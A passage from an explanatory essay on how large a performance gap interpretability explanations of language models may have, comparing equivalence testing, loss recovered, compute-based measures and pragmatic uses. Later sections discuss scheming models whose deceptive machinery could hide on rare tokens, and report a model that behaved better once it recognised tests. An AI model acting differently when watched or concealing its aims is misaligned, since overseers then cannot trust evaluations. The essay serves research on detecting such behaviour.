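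- a docstring circuit in a small model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function
- an induction circuit in another small model, which continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text.

The other two were synthetic. A program called Tracr converts hand-written code into a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance.

Shi and colleagues reasoned that if a circuit is as good as the model, each should outperform the other about half the time. For every input they recorded whether the circuit scored higher than the model. Their null hypothesis is

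$$H_0: \left| P(\text{circuit scores higher}) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| < \epsilon$$

with the tolerance $\epsilon$ set at 0.1. A circuit therefore counts as equivalent if it wins on between 40% and 60% of inputs.

None of the four circuits from trained models passed. The IOI circuit won on 24% of inputs, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%. Shi and colleagues count the two synthetic circuits as passing, because those perform identically to their models by design. (The caption of their results table gives the ticks and crosses the opposite meaning, but the text is clear.)

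Despite its name, the test puts the burden of proof on the critic, because its null hypothesis is that the circuit is equivalent to the model. A small sample therefore makes the circuit more likely to pass. With five prompts, the test can't reject any circuit. Even one that loses to the model all five times has a p-value of about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.) With ten prompts, a circuit that wins twice still passes.

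Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the desirable result of this test is to keep the null hypothesis, and that they did not study how often the test keeps it wrongly. This doesn't undermine the four failures, since the test limits the risk of failing an equivalent circuit to 5%, but a pass would have been much weaker evidence. The test could be reversed so that a pass requires evidence of equivalence, such as a 90% confidence interval for the circuit's win rate that lies between 40% and 60%. That would take about 70 prompts even if the circuit won exactly half the time.

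Another weakness is that the statistic measures how often a circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that scores 0.001 below the model on every input has a win rate of zero and fails, even though the difference is negligible. A circuit that scores 3 points above the model on half of the inputs and 3 points below on the rest has a win rate of 50% and passes. The low win rates in the experiment show that three of the circuits did worse than the model on at least nine inputs in ten, but not that they were "much worse", as Shi and colleagues describe them.

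The same problem arises with the synthetic circuits. A perfect copy of the model ties with it on every input, so its win rate is zero and the formula, taken literally, would reject it. Shi and colleagues recognise that the test can't handle ties and report no win rate for these two circuits.

TOST on the average shortfall avoids both problems, because it uses the size of each difference and puts the burden on the person proposing the circuit. It does need a margin in units of the score, whereas a win rate of 50% looks like a natural target that needs no knowledge of logits. Yet the tolerance of 0.1 is a margin too, and Shi and colleagues don't say why they chose it. (They also compared the circuits with random ones, which is a test of something else.)

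### Circuits that do better than the model

A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug works worse than the old one, because working better is not a problem. For generics, regulators guard against differences in both directions, because too little of the drug may leave the illness untreated and too much may cause side effects.

A circuit is like a generic drug in this respect, because a faithfulness score above 1 is also a gap. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* studies how a small language model handles sentences that invite a wrong reading, such as "After the politician signed the bill was…", where "the bill" at first looks like the thing signed. In an extreme case, a circuit of 65 features (directions found by a sparse autoencoder) had a faithfulness score of 3.48 on this type of sentence. Measured from the ablated baseline,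 it leaned towards one reading about three and a half times as strongly as the model did.

A one-sided test would pass that circuit whatever the margin. The paper treats the score as a sign that the circuit lacks important features, and reports that a score near 1 would take many hundreds of features. Some of the missing features must restrain the model's preference, since adding them all brings it back down.

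A one-sided test also encourages researchers to prune components they should keep. Removing components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, raises the circuit's performance, so a researcher can then remove components that help and still pass. The resulting circuit is smaller but lacks both kinds of component. A two-sided test limits how far the circuit can outperform the model, but it can't detect omissions whose effects cancel out on average. Such cancellation may be why the naïve IOI circuit came within 0.1 of the model while lacking both the negative and the backup name movers.

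*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies the restoration test described earlier to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, measuring how much of the original logit difference is recovered on each prompt. Its criterion is one-sided: a circuit is certified once the lower confidence limit for its average recovery reaches a threshold. A circuit of 13 attention heads was certified at 0.90 after 102 prompts and at 0.95 after 357. A circuit of three heads needed 110 and 840 prompts for the same thresholds.

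Asiaee's confidence intervals remain valid however often researchers check their results. TOST in its usual form relies on ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only if researchers fix the number of prompts beforehand. Researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when they like what they see. If they keep adding prompts until an ordinary interval fits inside the margin, they have many chances to succeed by luck, and the error rate rises above 5%.

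The recovery score is capped at 1, so a circuit that brings back three times the original logit difference on a prompt is counted as fully recovering it. The cap prevents a surplus on one prompt from making up for a deficit on another, but it also gives a perfect score to a circuit that overshoots on every prompt. A certificate based on this score supports the claim that the circuit can do the task. To support the claim that the circuit behaves like the model, a researcher needs a measure that counts departures in both directions. Asiaee's method also works with measures of that kind.

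The two limits can be different distances from zero. A researcher who worries more about a circuit losing the behaviour than exaggerating it could allow a surplus of 0.50 but a shortfall of only 0.30. TOST works the same way with unequal limits, but the researcher then has to justify two numbers.

### How researchers have chosen the margin

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends choosing the margin before seeing the data, on practical, clinical or economic grounds. TOST appeared in many papers on language models in 2026, but such grounds are scarce in that field, and researchers have looked for substitutes.

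One basis for the margin is the spread of the scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, because 3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) uses 0.25 points on a five-point scale and justifies this as stricter than the common rule of thumb of half a standard deviation, which would have been 0.44 points. The 90% interval for the difference between its two models ran from 0.002 to 0.229, entirely above zero but within the margin.

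These conventions can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented example, the shortfall has a standard deviation of 1.0, so a margin of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.20 and a margin of half a standard deviation is 0.50. With 200 prompts, the circuit fails the test at the first margin but passes at the second. A margin of this type also grows when the prompts become more varied, but added variety is no reason to tolerate a larger gap.

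Another substitute is the variation that an arbitrary choice in the experiment would produce anyway. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) wanted to show that a simple linear probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations, did as well as a more complex one. The results differed by up to 0.015 (on a correlation scale) depending on which of the three best layers he read from, so he set the margin at twice that, 0.03. The two kinds of probe were equivalent across ten models. When he tuned the complex probe's settings in a separate comparison, however, its advantage exceeded 0.03 in eight of eleven cases, which shows that an equivalence result covers only the versions compared.

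Researchers can also base the margin on effects they already know about. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of 5 percentage points to compare the models in its top group, because the next group is 30 to 48 points behind. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), which concerns models that generate actions instead of text, sets a 2% margin using cases where the true effect is zero. The measured effect in those cases was at most 1.44% after allowing for uncertainty, while the weakest effect that the paper treats as real was 5.93%.

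This last method would suit circuits fairly well. Researchers could measure the gap for circuits known to be correct, such as those built with Tracr, and the gap when they leave out one component known to matter. A sensible margin would lie between the two, but that range may be wide. In "Making two action heads agree", a margin of 5% would also have separated the two sets of cases.

Sometimes the margin has no recorded reason. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) uses a margin of 10 percentage points in the probability of success and acknowledges that its archived materials contain no justification based on costs or sample size. One measured difference was a loss of 10.00 points, exactly at the margin.

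The choice of margin can decide the conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares versions of a language model that differ in how they route each token to specialised parts of the network. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in cross-entropy loss, and all ten were equivalent at a margin of 0.03.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively and should stop testing against one. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data would support, with 95% confidence that the true difference is below it. In the invented example, this margin is about 0.32 with 200 prompts and 0.59 with 20. Readers can compare it with the gap they could accept. The idea goes back to the statistician Wilfred Westlake in 1976, before regulators settled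 on fixed margins.

Critics reply that this isn't a test, because every data set passes at the margin calculated from it. One of them, Ng, pointed out in 2003 that if someone repeated the experiment exactly, the new data would pass at the old margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning answer that the reported figure is an upper limit on the difference, and that such a limit is more useful to decision-makers than a verdict based on a margin they may not accept. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes a middle position. It reports margins calculated from the data but calls them exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects without establishing that the remaining ones are negligible. It treats a result as inconclusive when the bound is larger than any defensible margin.

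Under either approach, someone has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. With 200 prompts, TOST shows that the example circuit's shortfall is below 0.36 but can't show that it is below 0.30, and the procedure gives no reason to choose 0.36 over 0.30 as the margin.

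## The view that the gap must be small when counted as lost capability

EMA objects to preserved shares because losing a modest share of a very large effect can still be serious. Several interpretability researchers object to the usual scores for sparse autoencoders on the same grounds, since the effect looks enormous only because ablation leaves the baseline model badly broken. They include Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's study of autoencoders for GPT-4; Lucius Bushnaq of the interpretability company Goodfire; and Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They prefer to measure how much weaker the model becomes when the explanation replaces it. Explanations that score well above 90% on the usual measure can do badly on this one.

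### Why loss recovered is usually high

Loss recovered is based on cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model has a loss of 2. Setting one layer's activation to zero raises the loss to 13, and putting in an autoencoder's reconstruction instead gives 3. The autoencoder's score is

$$\frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

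A model with a loss of 2 is about as unsure of the next token as a person choosing among 7 equally likely options ($e^2 \approx 7.4$). With a loss of 3, there are about 20 options. Someone who reads "91%" will probably miss this difference and assume that the model works almost as well as before.

The score is high because the baseline is bad. A model that gave the same probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8, so the ablated model in the example predicts worse than guessing at random. Even a table of word frequencies, which ignores the preceding text, would score 55% if it had a loss of 7. With the table as the baseline, the autoencoder's score would drop from 91% to 80%.

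The zero baseline is still common. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses it, following SAEBench, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports autoencoders that score between 0.94 and 0.98. In one case, ten times as much training data raised the score only from 0.972 to 0.977. Perhaps the extra data hardly helped, but even a real improvement would look small on a scale this compressed at the top.

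*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives all three losses for a language model that predicts cell types. The researchers replaced every MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP while using only a few features at a time. The loss rose from 2.48 to 4.63, compared with 12.67 when they removed the MLPs. By the formula, the transcoders recovered 79%. Yet the model's uncertainty rose from the equivalent of about 12 equally likely options to more than 100, which the paper describes as "some degradation".

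### Converting a loss into training compute

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and his colleagues propose measuring how much pretraining compute (the calculation used to train a model on general text) would produce a model with the same loss as the one containing their autoencoder. The autoencoder rewrites the residual stream, which is the running total of the components' outputs. Even a very poor explanation scores well when compared with zeroing the residual stream, because zeroing removes nearly everything the model has computed about the text so far.

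1. Put the autoencoder's reconstruction into the full model and measure the loss.
2. Take a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, and fit a curve to their losses. Researchers call this a scaling curve.
3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the loss from step 1.
4. Divide it by the compute used to train the full model.

Scaling curves often have the form

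$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the compute and $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. As an invented example, let $C$ be a share of the full model's compute, with $E = 1.5$, $A = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.15$. The full model ($C = 1$) then has a loss of 2, as before. Solving for $C$ gives

$$C = \left(\frac{L - 1.5}{0.5}\right)^{-1/0.15}$$

| Loss with the explanation in place | Loss recovered (baseline 13) | Equivalent compute |
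|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 53% |
| 2.10 | 99.1% | 30% |
| 2.20 | 98.2% | 11% |
| 2.50 | 95.5% | 1% |
| 3.00 | 90.9% | 0.07% |

With the autoencoder that scored 91%, the model performs as well as one trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. The two columns differ so much because most of the fall in loss from 13 to 2 happens very early in training, and the last few hundredths take most of the compute.

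The real result for GPT-4, a score of 98.2% but only 10% of the compute, is similar to the row for 2.20. The OpenAI team trained the 16-million-feature autoencoder on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Their paper gives the conventional score only in a footnote, "for completeness".

Replacing the activations at a single layer caused the drop to 10%. To study how features in different layers interact, researchers have to replace several layers at once, and the errors can build up.

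### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few researchers have measured the gap in compute. Bushnaq and colleagues did so in 2026 for their decomposition of a small language model's weights, and the only earlier case they knew of was the GPT-4 autoencoder. They used the model's own training record to find when it first reached the same loss as the decomposition. This avoids training a series of other models, but it probably makes the decomposition look better, because a model stopped partway through training is usually worse than the best model one could train with the same compute.

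Their method estimates how important each component is on each input. The result depends on which components they leave in.

| Components left in the model | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important components weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
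| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% is the least informative of these figures, because nothing has been ablated. It shows that the simple matrices nearly add up to the original weights, and that even a rise of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the compute. The 11.8% is closer to what people want from the decomposition, an account of the few components that matter on a given input. About 205 of the roughly 10,000 components in use have an importance above zero at any one position in the text.

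A score of 11.8% for the whole model compares well with 10% for one layer of GPT-4. But the decomposed model is tiny, with four layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently.

Other recent work measures how often the replacement and the original make the same prediction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model at Anthropic with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can each contribute to the output of several layers. Their largest version had 10 million features and chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, to exclude easy tokens, so agreement would presumably be higher on ordinary text. There is no simple way to convert the 50% into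 compute, but this choice of prompts addresses the same worry, that a replacement can score well by getting the easy part right.

*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small subgraph, made up mostly of components in the early layers, can reproduce the most probable part of a model's output. So an explanation can score well on a measure of agreement that depends mainly on the most likely tokens, even if it leaves out most of the model. Such a measure may also overrate explanations of large models more than those of small ones, if a small fraction of a large model is enough to predict most common tokens.

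Ameisen and colleagues found the remaining gap too large for studying the original model on a particular prompt. So for each prompt, they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the true output, and hold the attention patterns fixed. The result matches the original model exactly, however poor the transcoder is, so the absence of a gap isn't evidence for the explanation. They test the explanation by changing features and checking whether the original model responds as predicted.

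### Causal scrubbing

Greenblatt and Shlegeris had worked with percentages of this kind before criticising them. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test a hypothesis about what each part of a model computes, which claims more than a hypothesis about which parts are involved. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a diagram of calculations and matches each calculation to a part of the model. A program then makes the swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is right.

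Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of the model only checks whether the input's first number is greater than 3. The program can then replace that part's activation on an input starting with 5 with its activation on an input starting with 8, because both numbers pass the check. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the program uses its activation from any other input. The program makes many swaps at once, and if the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

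*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. If "Dursley" has already appeared in a text, for example, induction heads help the model complete "Durs" with "ley". On tokens where induction heads tend to help, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

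The standard account of induction heads makes separate claims about what a head searches for, how it identifies the right place in the earlier text, and what it copies from there. These claims restored 51%, 79% and 90% of the difference when tested one at a time, but only 35% when tested together. The revised hypothesis restored 62%, 76% and 91%, but the version that reached 91% did so partly by claiming less, since it left several first-layer heads unchanged without explaining what they contribute. A more specific version restored 86%.

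The percentages look low here because the baseline removes only the induction heads. The explanation that restored 35% left the model with a loss of about 0.194. If the baseline were instead a broken model with a hypothetical loss of 11, the same explanation would score 99.7%.

In the other experiment, a model classified strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. One hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed model still had a loss of 1.22. Ignoring the string and always giving "balanced" a 26% chance, its frequency in the data, would produce a loss of only 0.57. Few people would guess from the 72% figure that the scrubbed model does worse than this constant prediction. The explanation may still have some value, because the model is very confident and a few confident mistakes raise the loss a great deal.

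One of the method's developers later wrote that his biggest regret about the research was thinking he knew how to interpret these numbers. He could not say whether a figure of 20% or 50% meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with some minor factors missing. He still thought the percentages could guide the search for explanations, but he wanted to judge the finished explanations by whether people could use them, for example to construct inputs that make the model fail.

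### The 2023 dialogue about how much must be explained

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues debated how complete an explanation of a language model has to be. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris took the sceptical side. Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

They pointed out that GPT-2 small already closes most of the performance gap between a mean-ablated baseline and GPT-4. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score highly without explaining anything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 can't. They roughly estimated that an explanation recovering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance on web text, measured from a baseline that knows only the frequencies of words or word pairs, would correspond to a model no better than GPT-3.5. For large models, they put the necessary level at about 99%.

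This is one of the few margins in interpretability with a stated reason. If the gap is larger than the performance difference between GPT-4 and its predecessor, the explanation may cover only what the predecessor could already do. As in the FDA's Xeloda example, the baseline is an older alternative rather than nothing.

Measuring the gap in compute does not by itself show how small it must be. Nanda suggested scoring explanations by the share of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 that they recover. Greenblatt and Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the old score, and that someone still has to decide how high it must be. Similarly, learning that GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted performs like a model trained with 10% of the compute makes the loss easier to appreciate, but whether 10% is enough depends on which capabilities the other 90% added.

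Nanda offered an example of good work at a lower level. His students had studied an attention head in GPT-2 small that seemed mainly to lower the probability of repeating words from earlier in the text. This account recovered 77% of the head's effect on the loss across ordinary text, and a more specific account recovered 30–40%. Greenblatt and Shlegeris didn't regard 30–40% as a complete explanation, and thought the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

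He found the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but questioned what it implies. He thought GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at predicting a few crucial tokens and about the same on the rest. A model with an explanation spliced into it could match GPT-3.5's average loss, for example because of a little added noise everywhere, and still predict those crucial tokens well. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accepted that an explanation below their threshold might cover some abilities specific to GPT-4, but argued that the average loss can't show whether it does.

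A test on a hard task would help to settle this. They gave the example of APPS, a set of programming problems, and supposed that GPT-4 solves 50% of them and GPT-3.5 solves 20%. An explanation of GPT-4 that let it solve 40% would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks. They doubted that anyone would find one soon, because writing programs uses a large part of the model, but they thought it was worth trying. Nanda expected that some big enough subgraph would always recover 80% of the difference between a large and a small model, but he was unsure whether a small subgraph could.

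### Whether the lost performance is really missing from the explanation

Nanda also objected that ablation disturbs the components that remain, so some of the damage may not come from anything the explanation omits. For example, a later component may rely on the usual size of the activations. He also expected models to contain so many small interacting rules that a figure as high as 99% would be very hard to reach. Greenblatt and Shlegeris asked why he blamed the ablation when the explanation could be wrong. They were open in principle to retraining the rest of the model, or fitting a linear correction, to separate the two causes.

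A result from October 2026 suggests that the disturbance can be large. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of the language model Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero. At first, this moved the model's predictions much further from the original's than transcoders did. After the researchers trained one linear map to adjust the remaining neurons' output, the predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders. A linear map can only recombine what the remaining neurons computed, so much of the initial gap did not reflect missing information.

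The pruned neurons still reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did. Some of what transcoders learn to reproduce therefore seems to make little difference to the model's predictions, which supports judging explanations by their effect on performance, as Gao and the others do. But the experiment also shows that a compute figure can overstate how much an explanation lacks when a small correction would close most of the gap. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the distance between the two models' predicted probabilities and did not convert it into compute, so the size of the overstatement in compute is unknown.

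### The argument from deception

The strictest demands come from people who want to use interpretability to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. One proposal is to list all of a model's features and check that none of them serves deception. Nanda was pessimistic about this approach because he thought it would require explaining something like 99.9% of the model's performance.

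The relevant machinery might matter on very few inputs. A commenter on the announcement of Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition guessed that this machinery might be active on about 1 in 10,000 tokens of pretraining text. If leaving it out raised the loss by 5 on each of those tokens, which is a drastic change, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005. With the figures from the autoencoder example, an explanation that omits the machinery entirely could score 99.995%.

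A threshold of 99.9% would not rule out this omission, because it allows the average loss to rise by 0.011, which is 22 times the 0.0005 rise the omission causes. The omission alone would exceed the threshold only if the machinery were active on more than about 1 token in 450. Converting the loss to compute doesn't solve the problem either, since on the invented scaling curve a rise of 0.0005 still leaves 99.3% of the compute.

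A scheming model might reason about its situation much more often than that, and a nearly complete explanation would then have to include the reasoning. The same reader expected the machinery to be active far more often in post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so researchers could measure the gap on text from that stage. But the threshold would then depend on a guess about how often a hidden mechanism operates, which is something the explanation was supposed to reveal.

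Even an explanation that recovers all of the performance might not rule out scheming. Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagined a huge program that reproduces the model exactly, in which a person can understand each variable and each step on its own. The steps could still combine to produce scheming without anyone noticing. They doubted that evidence from interpretability would ever lower their estimate of the odds of scheming by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold reduction would be useful, but it would only lower a probability of 20% to a little over 2%.

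Finding deception may be much easier than ruling it out. An incomplete explanation could help researchers construct a situation in which a model tries to take over, and the model's behaviour would then be strong evidence regardless of the explanation's score. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accepted this, but thought simpler methods, such as questioning the model or training a probe on its activations, might work as well.

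### The cost of the unit and the value of partial explanations

Nanda has agreed that autoencoders look poor when measured in compute, but he considers the conversion difficult because the right scaling curve is hard to find. OpenAI had a series of smaller models with the same design and training setup as GPT-4, but researchers elsewhere often work on models that other companies trained. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), for instance, decomposes the weights of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Expressing its results in compute would require the losses of comparable models trained with less compute. Supporters of measuring in compute reply that many model families already include smaller versions, and that training a few more takes little compute compared with training the large one.

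The curve also has to be precise. On the invented curve, an explanation with a loss of 2.05 is worth 53% of the compute and one with a loss of 2.10 is worth 30%, so an error of a few hundredths in the fitted curve could change the verdict. The compute figure depends on where in the model the explanation is inserted. Replacing the output of one attention layer usually raises the loss much less than replacing the residual stream, because less information passes through it. An autoencoder for attention could therefore have a better compute figure than the GPT-4 autoencoder while capturing a smaller share of what it was meant to explain. Researchers who only want to rank autoencoders for the same layer of the same model can use the rise in loss directly, since converting it to compute doesn't change the order.

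Nanda disagrees more fundamentally about what a large gap implies. In the dialogue he held that an explanation can be useful if it covers an important part of how a model does something, or even the gist. He also suspected that autoencoders could be useful tools despite a large loss of compute. Greenblatt and Shlegeris didn't rule this out, but they wanted to see such an explanation do something useful and be compared with simpler methods. They would not treat a low percentage as a sign of progress in itself.

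By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models and saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. On this view, which some call pragmatic interpretability, the acceptable gap depends on what the explanation is used for.

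## The view that the intended use decides the gap

A performance gap that makes an explanation useless for one purpose may be harmless for another. If so, researchers should decide how large a gap to allow by asking what someone who relies on the explanation could lose, as drug regulators already do for patients.

### What patients would lose

EMA wants a clinical justification of the margin before it accepts that a new drug works nearly as well as the established one. The company should explain what difference patients could accept and why, citing other trials in the same disease, including trials whose investigators judged a difference of a certain size irrelevant. EMA also recommends consulting specialists or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse.

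It says the margin should be smaller than the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that matters to a patient. Suppose people with chronic pain begin to notice a change at 10 points on a 100-point scale. With a margin of 10, a drug could pass even if it left the average patient 9 points worse off and many patients well over 10 points worse off. The margin should also be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective. If no trial of a feasible size could rule out a loss that matters, the company has to acknowledge that it can't show what it wanted to show, and may not choose a wider margin just because it is achievable.

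The loss from a circuit's errors falls on whoever relies on it. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) defends the view that the intended use of any scientific model decides how much error is acceptable. On her account, a model is adequate only for a particular purpose, kind of user, method and set of circumstances. For example, researchers used a simulation of the Rhine delta to compare water policies for the Netherlands. Its evaluators checked whether it placed water levels in a key set of lakes on the correct side of the thresholds at which significant damage begins. An error of a few centimetres is serious only when a lake is close to its threshold. The method also affects how much error is acceptable. Weather forecasters, for example, can use a model with a known bias if they correct for it afterwards.

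### The smallest effect size of interest

Psychologists who run equivalence tests base the margin on the smallest effect size of interest, the smallest effect that would matter in theory or practice. In the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens describes several ways to find it.

Sometimes a theory determines how large a gap has to be to matter. One group of researchers tested the idea that women's faces redden on the fertile days of their cycle as a signal to men. Redness increased in the 22 women they measured, but by less than the naked eye can detect, so it could hardly work as a signal. For a language model that always outputs its most probable token, the nearest equivalent is a change in the logits too small to alter which token it outputs.

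In the anchor-based method, researchers ask people directly whether they noticed a change. Participants in one study filled in a mood questionnaire twice, several days apart, and said whether their mood had changed. Among those who said it had changed "a little", scores had changed by an average of 0.26 points for positive mood and 0.28 for negative mood, on a scale from 1 to 5. A treatment meant to produce a noticeable improvement should therefore improve scores by about 0.3 points. Interpretability researchers could similarly find the faithfulness score below which people who work from the explanation start to mispredict the model.

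A cost-benefit analysis estimates how large an effect must be to justify the cost of producing it. If people would pay about $40 to avoid a day of eye irritation, a programme that costs $20 per person per year has to prevent at least half a day of irritation per person each year.

Some conventions for setting a bound are easier to apply but aren't based on how much an effect matters. In the "small telescopes" approach to replication, the bound is the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For a study of 20 people, that is about 0.36 standard deviations. If the original study had included more people, the bound would be smaller, though an effect of a given size would matter just as much.

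Most psychologists seem not to justify the margin they choose. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, cite a review in which only 23 of 122 equivalence studies justified their margin. They also examined 60 bounds from studies that tried to show that an effect was large enough to matter. Seventeen had no justification, and another 15 came from effect sizes in earlier research. They advise against taking bounds from earlier effect sizes, because the size of an effect doesn't show whether it is important.

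### Pragmatic interpretability

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind in December 2025, argues for judging interpretability by its uses. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had found designs that scored better on loss recovered, but they could not say how much the improvement mattered. A perfect score was unrealistic, and nobody knew how to interpret a smaller error that was still above zero. The team asked "What error do we need" and how that error would translate into knowledge of what autoencoders can do.

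They now recommend measuring progress on a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. A good proxy task is one where success would convince researchers that they had come closer to that goal. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but it mostly did not. Autoencoders were useful, though, for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, similarly want to judge the field's findings by the decisions and interventions they make possible.

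The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, its rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Without having to explain the rest of the model, researchers found a direction in its activations that tracked this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

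The example also shows that success on a task can leave the explanation in doubt. The direction might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to recognising tests, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doesn't believe this happened but thinks it is important to check. Ruling it out requires knowing what the direction represents, which is a question about faithfulness.

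Gao defended the older goal of full understanding the same month, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks understanding matters most when behaviour can't settle the question, as when a model might be scheming. He also expects many pragmatic methods to break eventually, and thinks people who know why a method works are more likely to get a warning. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests available, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now and move to stricter ones as methods improve. This fits EMA's rule about achievable margins. A weaker test can guide research, but passing it doesn't make the remaining loss acceptable.

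Proxy tasks can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the DeepMind post, warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to drift from its purpose once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

Judging an explanation by how well it serves a task still requires choosing an acceptable margin. If an explanation helps auditors find the hidden goal in seven models out of ten, someone has to decide whether seven is enough. They can consider the harm that the three missed goals might do, but it is hard to judge a gap of 0.46 logits this way.

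### The gap that three uses could bear

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler model that has to answer the questions people care about. Its error is the average over those questions:

$$L_\mu(E) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(E(q), f(q))\big]$$

Here $E(q)$ is the explanation's answer to question $q$, $f(q)$ is the full model's answer, $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are, and $\mu$ describes how often each question comes up. The intended use determines $\mu$, $D$ and the tolerable error. There are no agreed margins for particular uses, so the following three cases are a proposal with invented figures.

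An explanation used to suggest hypotheses can have a very large gap, because the researcher then tests those hypotheses on the full model. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of a model's 144 attention heads cause it to get dates wrong. Three heads are responsible, and checking a head in the full model takes an hour. Checking all of them would take 144 hours, or 48 hours per responsible head. A circuit of 12 heads that includes only one of the three is wrong about 11 heads and misses two, but checking its heads would still identify a responsible one within 12 hours. Each false lead takes only an hour to rule out. Even the circuit that scored 0.21 in the study by Marks and colleagues might be good enough for this use. The explanation only has to produce leads with less work than simpler methods would, and the researcher has to check them.

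Developers might want to edit a model that picks the stereotyped pronoun 80% of the time in sentences where either pronoun would fit, and they might accept a rate of 55%. Measured from an even split, the preference must fall from 30 percentage points to 5, so the edit must remove five-sixths of it. If the developers edit only the circuit the explanation identifies, at most a sixth of the preference may arise outside that circuit.

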